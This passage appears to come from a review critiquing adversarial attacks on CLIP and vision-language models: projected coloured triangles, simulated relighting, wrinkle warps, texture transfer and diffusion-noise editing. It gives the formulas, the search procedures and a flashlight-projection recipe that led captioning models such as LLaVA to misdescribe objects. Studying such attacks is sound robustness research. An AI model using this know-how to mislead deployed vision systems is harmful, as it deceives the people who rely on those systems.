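Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, went back to a local change that someone could project onto a real object. Their attack, MSLA, puts one coloured triangle on the picture. To make sure that the three corners always form a triangle of reasonable size, they draw a circle with centre $(x, y)$ and radius $r$ and place the corners on it at three angles:

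$$x_i = x + r\sin\phi_i, \qquad y_i = y + r\cos\phi_i, \qquad i = 1, 2, 3.$$

The attacker sets nine numbers: two for the circle's centre, one for its radius, three for the angles and three for the red, green and blue values. The radius runs from 10 pixels to a fifth of the picture's shorter side, and the circle must fit inside the picture. The triangle's transparency stays at 0.5.

A genetic algorithm does the search. It starts with 50 random triangles and scores each on CLIP. Small random tournaments pick the better ones as parents, which swap some of their numbers, and a few numbers then change at random to form the next generation. It repeats this for up to 200 generations and stops as soon as CLIP's top label is no longer the true one. The score to minimise is

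$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \log\big(p_y + \epsilon\big) - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k ,$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the nine numbers and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The entropy $H$ is large when CLIP spreads its probability over many labels, so the score favours triangles that leave CLIP undecided. This is not quite the same as favouring a wrong answer. Suppose that two triangles both lower the true label to 30%, and that there are 80 labels. One triangle gives the other 70% to a single wrong label, and the score is about $-1.8$. The other spreads the 70% evenly over all 79 wrong labels, which gives a score of about $-4.9$, although CLIP still answers correctly. The stopping rule limits the harm, because the search ends as soon as it meets a triangle that changes the label.

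Zhao and colleagues compared this score with two simpler ones. Minimising the probability $p_y$ alone reduced the accuracy of OpenCLIP, one of their four models, to 44%. A logarithmic score reduced it to 31%, and the full score to 29%. The gap between 44% and 31% is odd. If the logarithmic score is the first term of the formula, it ranks any set of triangles in the same order as $p_y$, and a tournament uses only the order, so the two searches should perform equally well apart from luck. Either the runs differed in some other way, or chance alone can produce a gap that large, in which case the 2 points that the entropy term adds may be luck too.

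### The same 300 photographs

Both attacks use a test that Liu and colleagues assembled from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with 80 object categories. They picked 30 categories, including zebra, pizza, stop sign and toilet, and chose ten photographs for each that clearly show the object. CLIP chooses among captions for all 80 categories. The test is much easier than ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so the figures below do not compare directly with the 2.2% that the optimised colour curves reached there.

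The table gives the percentage of the 300 photographs that each model labels correctly. The letter after a model's name shows the size of its image encoder (B for base, L for large, G for giant), and the number is the width in pixels of the patches it cuts the picture into.

| Condition | OpenCLIP B/16 | MetaCLIP L/14 | EVA-CLIP G/14 | OpenAI CLIP L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
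| Natural-light attack | 94 | 97 | 97 | 93 |
| Shadow attack | 84 | 82 | 95 | 79 |
| ITA, random lamps | 71 | 81 | 93 | 67 |
| ITA, optimised lamps | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 |
| MSLA | 29 | 23 | 36 | 11 |

The papers define success rate differently. Liu and colleagues report 54% for ITA on OpenCLIP, which counts every image the model gets wrong after the attack, including the 3% it already got wrong. Zhao and colleagues report 82% for MSLA on OpenAI CLIP, which is the drop in accuracy from 93% to 11%. Among the photographs each model originally labelled correctly, the success rates are at least 53% for ITA and at least 88% for MSLA.

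The row for random lamps is the most informative one for ITA. Liu and colleagues drew these lamps at random, without any search, and had IC-Light relight the photograph. This did half as much damage as the optimised ITA attack on OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP, and about 60% as much on OpenAI CLIP. It also did at least as much damage as the optimised shadow attack on every model, although the difference on MetaCLIP is one point. Much of ITA's advantage over the shadow attack therefore comes from relighting with IC-Light, and the search adds the rest.

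IC-Light's exact contribution is less clear. Some of the loss under random lamps must be due to unusual lighting, and some may be due to the redrawing itself. Liu and colleagues could have separated the two by relighting each photograph with lamps that imitate its original lighting, but they did not run this control. They judged from examples that the objects stay the same, and used GPT-4o rather than people to score how natural the pictures look.

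Liu and colleagues take their results as a sign that larger models resist relighting slightly better, and Zhao and colleagues suggest the same for the language models built on top. EVA-CLIP, the largest of the four, does best under both attacks, but the rest of the table doesn't support the idea. MetaCLIP and OpenAI CLIP have encoders of the same size, yet ITA leaves one at 64% and the other at 51%. Under MSLA, both do worse than the smaller OpenCLIP. The models also differ in their training data, and four models are too few to separate its effect from that of size.

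Images made to fool CLIP also mislead systems that use its image encoder. Both teams tested them on models that describe pictures and answer questions about them, and used GPT-4 to grade the output. LLaVA-1.5 answered 68% of questions correctly on the original photographs, 59% under random lamps, 48% under ITA and 24% under MSLA. This is a weak test of transfer, because LLaVA-1.5 uses OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the encoders the attacks were optimised against. The results do show that the language model did not make up for the encoder's errors.

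### Reprinted baselines and small samples

MSLA's comparison with older attacks probably reuses earlier measurements. The rows for no attack, natural light, shadow and ITA are identical in the ITA paper, the MSLA paper and Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, whose attack covers the picture with synthetic rain and uneven light. Clean accuracy could match in a rerun, since labelling an unaltered photograph involves no chance. The attacks do involve chance, and ITA's search begins from random lamps, so independent runs would be unlikely to give identical results.

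The captioning scores nearly settle the matter. The papers report the same GPT-4-assigned grades to two decimal places, and they share a mistake. Under the natural-light attack, LLaVA-1.5's score falls by 1.60, from 78.60 to 77.00, but all three papers print a fall of 1.63. For one version of BLIP-2, another captioning model, both Liu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues print a fall of 11.88, although their own scores, 74.96 and 62.01, give 12.95. Zhao and colleagues say that they strictly followed ITA's protocol and used the identical photographs, but they almost certainly copied the baseline figures. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, whose attack wrinkles the picture, come close to saying so when they write that they kept the same data source to match "the reported baselines".

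Copying results is common, saves computing time, and is defensible when the 300 photographs are the same, but it means that the shadow and natural-light results rest on one run by one team, who were presenting a rival attack. Liu and colleagues kept the settings from the original papers and changed only the target model. Those settings were for traffic signs, and nobody has shown that they suit photographs of beds or cows. The shadow attack's 79% on OpenAI CLIP may therefore reflect its settings more than CLIP's robustness to shadows. The older attacks should be retuned and rerun before anyone concludes that CLIP resists them.

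A copied baseline row is also a fair comparison only if the later team used the same setup, including the caption template and the list of candidate labels. In the rain paper, Hu and colleagues mention the 80 COCO labels when describing the method, but 30 selected categories when describing the experiments. Using 30 labels instead of 80 would give CLIP 50 fewer wrong answers to choose from.

The sample is small but large enough to support the main finding. Each photograph counts for a third of a point, and for an accuracy near 50% the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. The smallest gap between ITA and MSLA is 17 points, on OpenCLIP, which is far outside that margin. Smaller differences mean little, such as the one between the rain attack, which leaves OpenAI CLIP at 54%, and ITA, which leaves it at 51%. That difference is about nine photographs. The margin also doesn't account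 for the choice of photographs. Liu and colleagues picked the 30 categories and the clear examples by hand, and both the clean accuracy and the drop under attack could be different on crowded or badly lit scenes.

### What the triangle covers

MSLA's figures are much lower than ITA's, but this may simply be because the triangle hides the object, and that explanation has to be ruled out. The largest triangle that fits in the circle is equilateral, with an area of $\tfrac{3\sqrt{3}}{4}r^2$. When $r$ is a fifth of the side of a square picture, the triangle covers 5.2% of the picture, and it covers less if the picture is not square. In the contest that Brown and colleagues proposed for unrestricted attacks, the object has to fill at least half of the picture, so a triangle of this size could cover no more than about a tenth of the object. COCO photographs have no such minimum. If a cell phone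 takes up 5% of the picture, the triangle could cover nearly all of it.

The triangle is also only half opaque. If the transparency works in the ordinary way, each covered pixel becomes the average of its old colour and the triangle's colour, which halves the contrast of the image underneath. A pixel at 200 under a black triangle drops to 100, a change 25 times as large as a 4/255 budget allows. A person can usually still recognise a zebra at half contrast. For a small object, or one that people recognise by a detail, half the contrast may not be enough, and CLIP's mistake would then be understandable.

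Zhao and colleagues varied the opacity and size of the triangle. The success rate was low when the opacity was below 0.3, rose sharply at 0.5 and levelled off towards 0.7. It also rose a lot when they increased the maximum radius from a tenth to a fifth of the shorter side, and rose further at three tenths. They chose a fifth because the larger triangle began to look like a broad occlusion. These results are what one would expect if the triangle works by covering the object, but also if its colour misleads CLIP, because a fainter or smaller triangle carries less colour too.

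MSLA lacks two controls that would distinguish between the explanations. Random triangles of the same size and opacity would show how much the film hurts CLIP's performance without any search, as the random lamps do for ITA. Restricting the optimised triangle to the background would show whether CLIP still fails when the object is uncovered.

Zhao and colleagues do offer heat maps made with Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of a picture that most affect a model's score. In one photograph, the highlighted region moved from a banana to the wheel of a cart, and OpenCLIP labeled the image "bicycle". In another, it moved from a bed to the wall behind it, and MetaCLIP's label was "kite". COCO photographs often contain several objects, so a triangle that weakens the evidence for one can lead CLIP to name another that is there, or something close to it, as in the bicycle case. A count of wrong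 labels doesn't distinguish this from labeling a bedroom wall "kite", which is a much stranger failure.

### Projecting the triangle onto real objects

For the physical test, Zhao and colleagues shone a flashlight through a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cutout onto real objects. They filmed each scene for 5 to 7 seconds with a phone on a tripod. They first searched for a triangle on frames of the clean video. Because they could not choose the colour freely, they started the search from the colour that the plastic sheet produced on camera.

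The attack worked on camera. Zhao and colleagues found that EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP mislabelled a larger share of video frames than OpenAI CLIP, whose heat maps barely changed when the light came on. The digital tests gave the reverse ranking, with OpenAI CLIP the easiest of the four models to fool, at 11% accuracy, and EVA-CLIP the hardest. So the digital figures are a poor guide to which model would fail under a real flashlight.

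Part of the reason may be that the digital triangle is averaged with the image, which can darken pixels, while a flashlight only adds light. On a white wall, a half-transparent blue triangle turns (255, 255, 255) into roughly (128, 128, 255), halving the red and green values. Real blue light adds blue and leaves red and green unchanged, unless the camera lowers its exposure in response. If the search against OpenAI CLIP relied on dark triangles, or on colours that the plastic sheet could not produce, its advantage would disappear in the physical test. Zhao and colleagues could check this by listing the colours that the digital search chose.

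The physical results are also limited as measurements. The frames of a short video from a fixed camera are nearly copies of one another, so 150 mislabelled frames from one scene are closer to one success than to 150. The number of objects and scenes matters more, but Zhao and colleagues describe the objects only as members of the COCO categories they could find. Their frame-level rates and example videos show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work on an object the attacker had not picked.

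Zhao and colleagues also filmed scenes for the captioning and question-answering models. Under the triangle, models described a bowl on a shelf as "a coffee table with a built-in sink" and mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. The researchers selected frames with wrong captions, so these examples don't show how often the models fail. They also didn't report how the models responded to the same scenes under an unoptimised triangle from the same flashlight, which is what an attacker without access to the model's scores would have.

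## Changing surface and texture: simulated wrinkles

When a piece of cloth wrinkles, parts of a photograph on it shift sideways and some get darker, but the photograph still shows the same object. The wrinkle attack in *When Surfaces Lie*, by Hu and colleagues, imitates this on digital photographs. It moves pixels as well as changing their values, whereas colour curves and lamps only change the values.

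### Why a small shift is a large pixel distance

In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) present an early attack that moves pixels. They point out that shifting a photograph by one pixel produces a large L2 distance, although people see the same picture. If the left half of a 224 by 224 picture is black and the right half is white, moving the edge one pixel to the right turns a column of 224 white pixels black. Each of those pixels changes by 255 levels, 64 times what a budget of 4/255 allows. The L2 distance is 25.9, about four times the maximum of 6.1 for a pixel attack within that budget.

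More generally, if the pixel at position $p$ takes its value from a nearby position $p + r$, it changes by roughly

$$x(p + r) - x(p) \approx r \cdot \nabla x(p),$$

which is the displacement times the slope of the picture's brightness at that point. A plain wall barely changes when it moves, while outlines, fur and lettering change a lot. At a sharp black-and-white edge, a budget of 4/255 allows a shift of about 1/64 of a pixel, so adversarial fine-tuning within that budget includes almost no movement of edges.

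Xiao and colleagues replaced the budget with a penalty on uneven movement. Each pixel $p$ gets its own displacement $(\Delta u_p, \Delta v_p)$, and the penalty adds up how much neighbouring pixels $q$ differ from it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \sum_{p}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}.$$

This penalty is zero when the whole image shifts sideways and large when the image is torn apart. The attack uses the classifier's gradients to find the displacements. It made two CIFAR-10 classifiers give a label chosen in advance at least 98.8% of the time.

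### From ripples to a wrinkled photograph

Hu and colleagues calculate the displacements from an imaginary surface lying over the picture, so a few settings control every pixel. The height of the surface at the point $(u, v)$ is a sum over three scales, large, medium and small:

$$z(u,v) = \sum_{s \in \{L, M, S\}}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K_s} a_s\, \phi_s(d_{s,k})\, e^{-\lambda_s d_{s,k}} .$$

Here $d_{s,k}$ is the distance from the point to the centre of the $k$-th ripple at scale $s$, $a_s$ is the strength of the ripples, $\lambda_s$ sets how fast they fade, and $\phi_s$ is a wave. The large and small scales use a sine, and the medium scale mixes a sine with a cosine. The attack draws the centres at random and adds two to four large ripples, four to six medium ones and six to eight small ones. Each ripple forms rings around its centre, so it only roughly imitates cloth, where folds often run in lines.

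The slope of the surface gives the displacement:

$$r_u = \gamma_u \frac{\partial z}{\partial u}, \qquad r_v = \gamma_v \frac{\partial z}{\partial v}.$$

Pixels on a steep slope move furthest, and pixels at the top of a ridge don't move. The attack then sets each pixel $(u, v)$ to the photograph's value at $(u + r_u, v + r_v)$, averaging the four nearest pixels if that point falls between them.

It is hard to tell how far the pixels move. If coordinates run from 0 to 1, the lowest settings Hu and colleagues allow ($a = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.4$), with a wave frequency of 1, shift pixels near the centre of a large ripple by half the width of the picture. That would scramble the photograph, so their program must scale the displacement down. They don't say by how much, and they don't give the frequency ranges.

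The last step changes the brightness. The attack multiplies each pixel by $b + \beta\hat z$, where $\hat z$ is the height rescaled to run from 0 at the lowest point to 1 at the highest. The base $b$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and the amplitude $\beta$ between 0.2 and 0.4. These settings can darken the image considerably, though Hu and colleagues call the adjustment mild. The lowest point of the surface loses between a fifth and three fifths of its brightness, and in the middle of both ranges every pixel gets between 10% and 40% darker. The shading also follows the height of the surface, whereas the brightness of a matte surface depends on which way it faces, so a real crease is often bright on one side and dark on the other.

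Hu and colleagues did not test warping and darkening separately, so their results don't show how much of the damage comes from warping. Darkening probably isn't the whole explanation, since four CLIP models lost at most 15% of their correct answers under Zimmerli and colleagues' random brightness changes, some of which darkened images more than Hu and colleagues did.

### A search with two goals

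The attack needs CLIP's probabilities but not its gradients. It measures how closely a wrinkled picture resembles the original with a likeness score, $S_{\text{perc}} = 0.3\,\text{SSIM} + 0.7\,(1 - \text{LPIPS})$. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical pictures. The score to maximise is

$$F = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha_2)\, S_{\text{adv}} + \alpha_2\, S_{\text{perc}} & \text{if CLIP's label is still correct,} \\ 1 + \eta\, S_{\text{perc}} & \text{if it is wrong,} \end{cases}$$

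where $S_{\text{adv}}$ is $-\log p_y$, with $p_y$ the probability of the true label, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Any picture that fools CLIP therefore scores higher than any picture that doesn't. The triangle attack stops at the first wrong label, but this search can continue and look for a picture that also fools CLIP and is closer to the original.

Hu and colleagues set the weight $\alpha_2$ to 0.3 and report that raising it made the attack succeed more often and the pictures look less natural. By their formula it should do the opposite, because $\alpha_2$ is the weight on likeness. Either the formula or the description has the two weights swapped, so it is unclear which goal has more weight while CLIP still answers correctly.

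The search is a genetic algorithm like the triangle attack's, with a population of eight and at most 350 evaluations per photograph, or about 43 rounds. Each round keeps the best settings and adds a few new random ones. As printed, the algorithm draws new ripple centres every time it renders a picture, even for settings it has kept, so settings that fooled CLIP in one round may fail in the next because the rings landed elsewhere. Part of the search is therefore trying many random pictures and keeping the best.

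### How much the search adds

Hu and colleagues report results for two versions of their attack, "random" and "best", on the 300 COCO photographs from the lighting tests. The first three rows of the table give the percentage of photographs that each model labels correctly. The last two rows give the drop in accuracy under the random version divided by the drop under the best version, for the wrinkles and for Liu and colleagues' relighting attack, ITA.

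| | OpenCLIP B/16 | MetaCLIP L/14 | EVA-CLIP G/14 | OpenAI CLIP L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
| Wrinkles, random | 52 | 68 | 75 | 53 |
| Wrinkles, best | 43 | 58 | 66 | 42 |
| Random drop as share of best, wrinkles | 83% | 75% | 72% | 78% |
| Random drop as share of best, ITA | 51% | 50% | 36% | 62% |

The most effective wrinkles fooled OpenCLIP and OpenAI CLIP on at least 55% of the photographs they had originally labelled correctly, MetaCLIP on at least 41% and EVA-CLIP on at least 33%. They beat optimised relighting by 18 percentage points on EVA-CLIP but by only three on OpenCLIP, a gap too small to mean much. The coloured triangle fooled all four models more often than the wrinkles did.

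Hu and colleagues never define "random", but they follow a lighting paper in which Liu and colleagues used the word for lamps drawn without any search. If Hu and colleagues mean the same, the random wrinkle attack draws one set of ripples per photograph from the allowed ranges and uses it unchanged. The search would then add only 9 to 11 points, and wrinkles of this strength would cause most of the damage even without an attacker.

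If "random" means one wrinkle with randomly drawn settings, the OpenCLIP results are strange. One such wrinkle left 52% of the photographs correctly labelled, and a search of up to 350 evaluations caused errors on only about one in six of those. Most of the vulnerable photographs would have to fail under almost any wrinkle, while the rest survived hundreds. This is possible, since a small or partly hidden object might fail easily and a large zebra might not. A poor search would also narrow the gap between the random and searched results. Alternatively, "random" may mean something else, such as the best settings with newly drawn centres. The gap would then measure how much the result depends on which centres are drawn, and the search's contribution would be unknown. The success rate after a single evaluation would decide between these readings.

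The captioning results show the same pattern. GPT-4's grade for LLaVA-1.5's captions fell from 78.60 on the original photographs to 56.58 on the random wrinkles and 54.51 on the best ones. OpenFlamingo's grades were 70.20, 33.59 and 30.18.

Hu and colleagues also ran the attack with one scale of ripple at a time, and small ripples generally did more damage than medium or large ones. This may simply be because small ripples are steeper. For the same height, doubling a wave's frequency doubles its slope, which determines how far pixels move. The result also fits the idea that CLIP depends on fine detail, which wrinkles disturb but, unlike an older attack, do not replace.

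### Copying texture from another class

The 2019 paper by Bhattad and colleagues that introduced the colouring attack cAdv also contains a texture attack, tAdv. It adds texture from a picture of the class the attacker wants, such as a nautilus, to a photograph of something else, such as a lighthouse. To describe texture, it runs both pictures through VGG-19, an image classifier, and computes Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features occur together regardless of their position, and so capture texture without layout. Bhattad and colleagues pair features from adjacent layers, which made the results look more natural than pairing features within one layer.

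The attack changes the photograph to minimise

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{texture}} + \beta\, J_{\text{adv}},$$

where $L_{\text{texture}}$ measures the difference between the two pictures' Gram matrices and $J_{\text{adv}}$ is the victim's classification loss for the wanted class. As the source of texture, Bhattad and colleagues choose the picture of that class whose features are closest to the photograph's, so that little has to change. They also stop after as few as 14 small steps, before the photograph starts to look like a painting.

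With $\alpha = 250$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the attack made three ImageNet classifiers give the chosen label to at least 98% of photographs they had labelled correctly. The largest pixel change averaged between 50 and 80 levels, depending on the settings. When crowd workers saw an attacked picture beside its original for three seconds, they picked the attacked one as real 41 to 43% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

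One result suggests that texture alone can determine the label. With $\beta = 0$, which removes the victim classifier from the objective, the attack still succeeded 99.61% of the time at $\alpha = 500$. This figure needs checking because the success rates at $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 0.0001$ are identical to two decimal places for three of the four values of $\alpha$, which could be a copying error.

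The pictures also transferred poorly. DenseNet-121 gave the chosen label to only 25% of those made against ResNet-50, and VGG-19 to 35%. If the added texture looked like a nautilus to classifiers in general, the pictures should have transferred more often. The attack may work partly like an ordinary pixel attack, through changes that matter to one network's features. Bhattad and colleagues tested no CLIP model.

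### Does CLIP go by shape or by texture?

Geirhos and colleagues made the standard test of whether a model relies on shape or texture. Their cue-conflict images combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as an airplane with the surface of a clock. A model's shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either class. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports a shape bias of 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 96% for people. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports values in between for CLIP, with 54% for a ViT-L/14 and 63% for a smaller ViT-B/32 trained on the same data, and finds that fine-tuning usually moves CLIP towards texture.

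In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) tested OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on the conflict pictures at successive stages of its training, with one caption for the shape and one for the texture. The model had a strong texture bias early on, which weakened as training continued.

These percentages depend on a flawed test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the conflict pictures. Their agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model may therefore choose the shape because the texture is unrecognisable. Kim and colleagues built a replacement from 6,000 clearer pictures, each showing either a shape or a texture. All three OpenCLIP models they tested had a statistically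 significant preference for shape on the new test, while only one had a significant preference on the old test. However, they used a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features instead of CLIP's zero-shot labels.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) avoided the conflict by weakening one cue at a time. For local shape, they cut the picture into a grid of 36 pieces and shuffled them. The table gives the share of original accuracy each viewer kept.

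| | Texture smoothed | Local shape shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% |
| CLIP ViT | 95% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |

CLIP came closest to people of all the models in this test. The smoothing was fairly gentle and left about half of the measured texture in place. The CLIP model scored ImageNet's classes directly, so it had probably been fine-tuned, and the zero-shot version may rely on texture even less.

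An attack like tAdv could therefore probably exploit CLIP's response to texture less than an ordinary ResNet-50's. That doesn't make CLIP safe from it, because these tests measure average preferences, and an attacker needs only one change that works on one photograph.

Shuffling an image's 36 pieces looks like a bigger change than wrinkling it, yet CLIP kept 76% of its accuracy after shuffling, while OpenCLIP kept only 54% under random wrinkles. Differences between the tests could explain this. Burgert and colleagues used 16 broad categories and mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence, and they did not darken the images. But people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second also lost about a quarter of their accuracy on the shuffled ones. Some of the wrinkled photographs may be just as hard for people to label, and Hu and colleagues did not test people.

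## Optimising inside a diffusion model

Colour curves, lamps and wrinkles each change one property of a photograph, which the attacker picks in advance. A diffusion model can change colour, texture and shape together, and an attacker who can run its denoising network can exploit this in two ways. One is to turn a photograph into the noise from which the model would regenerate it, then adjust that noise until the regenerated picture fools the classifier. The other is to let the model generate a picture as usual and push it towards a wrong label between denoising steps. Some attacks use a generator without access to its internals. The relighting attack on CLIP only sets a few lamps and has IC-Light render the scene, and other attackers search over prompts.

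### Editing a photograph through its noise

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, edit photographs with an attack called ACA (Adversarial Content Attack). It uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image latent diffusion model. A captioning model, BLIP-2, first describes the photograph, and the description becomes the prompt. ACA then runs the DDIM sampler in reverse. At each step the network estimates the noise $\epsilon_\theta$ in the current latent $z_t$, which also gives an estimate of the clean latent:

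$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad z_{t+1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t).$$

The second formula mixes the two estimates again at the next noise level. After 50 steps the photograph has become noise $z_T$. ACA uses null-text inversion to correct the errors that build up during denoising, optimising the empty prompt's embedding for ten steps at each denoising step.

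The attacker now has a noise, a caption embedding and a set of empty-prompt embeddings that together reproduce the photograph. ACA changes only the noise, because the caption carries the meaning of the picture and the empty-prompt embeddings keep the reconstruction accurate. With $G$ for the whole chain of denoising and decoding, $F$ for the classifier and $y$ for the correct label, the attack solves

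$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \kappa}\; \mathrm{CE}\big(F(x'), y\big) - \beta\,\|x' - x\|^2, \qquad x' = G(z_T + \delta).$$

CE is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which grows as the classifier loses confidence in the correct label. The squared distance, with $\beta = 0.1$, keeps the result near the original. The limit $\kappa$ is also 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1, so no value in the noise changes by more than about a tenth of that standard deviation.

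Calculating the exact gradient with respect to $\delta$ would require storing 50 passes through the denoising network, which would not fit in the GPU's memory. Chen and colleagues replace the derivative through those passes with a constant. If the noise estimate did not depend on $z_T$, the clean latent would equal $z_T / \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$ plus a fixed term, and its derivative would be $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$, about 14.58. They therefore multiply the gradient at the clean latent by 14.58 and use the result as the gradient at the noise.

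This is a rough approximation because the noise estimate does depend on $z_T$. The value of the constant makes no difference as long as it is positive, because ACA divides each gradient by its total size. ACA then adds momentum and moves every number in the noise by a fixed step of 0.04, up or down according to the sign of the result. In practice, the attack raises a number in the noise wherever raising the same number in the finished latent would increase the classifier's loss.

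### What ACA's margins measure

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the gradients of one of four ImageNet classifiers at a time (the surrogate) to guide the attack. They then tested the resulting images on nine other ImageNet classifiers. They report an improvement of 13.3 to 50.4 percentage points over earlier unrestricted attacks. None of the models was CLIP, so the results don't directly measure how well the attack works against it.

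The upper figure also comes from a comparison with a very weak attack. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ACA's pictures fooled the other classifiers 59.5% of the time. ADef's pictures, which are only slightly deformed photographs, did so 9.1% of the time, little more than the 6.8% error rate on the untouched photographs. ACA's lead over the best earlier attack ranges from 14.1 points with one surrogate to 22.5 with another. The lower figure of 13.3 does not appear in the results.

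These margins are for transfer, which is how often a picture made against one model (the surrogate) fools a different one. Against the surrogate itself, ACA succeeded on 88 to 93% of photographs, while an early version of the colour-curve attack succeeded on about 99% for every surrogate. ACA's reported advantage is therefore limited to attackers who can't obtain the victim's weights, whereas most research on CLIP assumes the attacker has them.

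ACA's evaluation includes a control that the relighting attack lacked. Chen and colleagues inverted and reconstructed the photographs without attacking them, and the classifiers' average error rate rose only from 6.8% to 7.4%. Reconstruction therefore explains almost none of ACA's success on these classifiers. It could matter more for CLIP, which they did not test this way.

The attacked pictures scored better than the original photographs on all five of Chen and colleagues' automatic quality measures. These measures don't compare a picture with its original, and some were trained on ratings of how attractive photographs are. A generator that turned a dull photograph of a coffee cup into an attractive photograph of a different cup would therefore score well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the subject sometimes changes, and suspect that BLIP-2's captions for those pictures are too vague.

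### Keeping the picture closer to the original

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared attacked pictures with their originals in *SCA*, and their results were much less favourable to ACA. Its average LPIPS distance from the original was 0.60, the largest of ten attacks, compared with 0.27 for the colouring attack cAdv and 0.14 for their own attack. ACA's tight limit on the noise evidently does not keep the picture the same.

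Their attack, SCA (Semantic-Consistent Unrestricted Adversarial Attack), changes the inversion. SCA uses a sampler that, unlike DDIM, adds fresh noise at every step, and it stores a separate noise map for each addition. It draws a noisy version $x_t$ of the photograph for every step, each with its own independent noise, and calculates the map that would take the sampler from one to the next:

$$n_t = \frac{x_{t-1} - \mu_t(x_t, x_{t+1}, c)}{\sigma_t}.$$

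Here $\mu_t$ is the network's prediction of the next latent, given the caption $c$, and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of fresh noise added at that step. Replaying the sampler with the stored maps reproduces the latent exactly, since each map contains the network's prediction error. SCA then changes only the starting noise $x_T$ and keeps the maps fixed. The maps hold much of the photograph's content, so the image drifts less.

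A faster sampler reduces the process to between 10 and 20 steps. LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about pictures, writes a longer caption than BLIP-2 does. Pan and colleagues show only one example, a coffee cup, in which the picture drifted from the original with the short caption but not with the long one. With no caption, the output stayed almost identical to the original and the attack failed.

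SCA also drops ACA's constant. It estimates the effect of the starting noise by trying random directions $r_m$ and seeing how the finished picture responds:

$$\nabla_{x_T} L \approx \frac{1}{Mh}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[\nabla_{\hat x_0} L \cdot \big(G(x_T + h\,r_m) - G(x_T)\big)\Big]\, r_m .$$

$L$ is the classifier's loss, $\hat x_0$ is the finished picture, $h$ is a small step and $M$ is the number of directions. If a direction changes the picture so that the loss rises, the attack moves that way. With ViT-B as the surrogate, this method fooled five classifiers 63% of the time on average, compared with 31% for ACA's constant. The constant probably does worse here than in ACA because SCA takes fewer, larger steps, as Pan and colleagues suggest.

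Pan and colleagues report that SCA takes 9.85 seconds per picture, compared with 125 for ACA. They call this 12 times faster than the state of the art, but four of the nine older attacks in their comparison are faster than SCA. The 9.85 seconds is also surprisingly low. ACA needed 65 seconds for ten rounds of 50 denoising steps, or 0.13 seconds per step. At that rate, ten rounds of ten steps would take SCA 13 seconds even without any random directions, each of which requires another full denoising. Stopping early, or running many denoisings in parallel on faster code, could explain the difference, but they do not list $M$ among their settings.

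SCA's advantage in success rate is mostly due to its averages including the surrogate, the easiest model to fool, while ACA's leave it out. The table gives the averages as Pan and colleagues print them, and SCA's average recalculated without the surrogate.

| Surrogate | ACA, printed | SCA, printed | SCA, surrogate left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-S | 56.9% | 60.9% | 57.5% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 54.4% | 58.4% | 54.5% |
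| ResNet-50 | 59.5% | 62.6% | 59.3% |
| ViT-B | 58.7% | 61.8% | 58.7% |

The two attacks transfer equally well, but SCA's images are more similar to the originals by automatic measures.

One of those measures is the cosine between CLIP's embeddings of the original and the attacked picture, which averaged 0.74 for ACA and 0.89 for SCA. ACA never used CLIP's gradients, yet its edits shifted CLIP's embedding by about 42 degrees. This doesn't show that CLIP's labels changed, because the embeddings of two ordinary photographs of coffee cups may be that far apart too. The cosine would also be the wrong measure for an attack on CLIP itself, because a low score could mean either that the picture changed or that the attack worked.

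### Steering the sampler towards a wrong label

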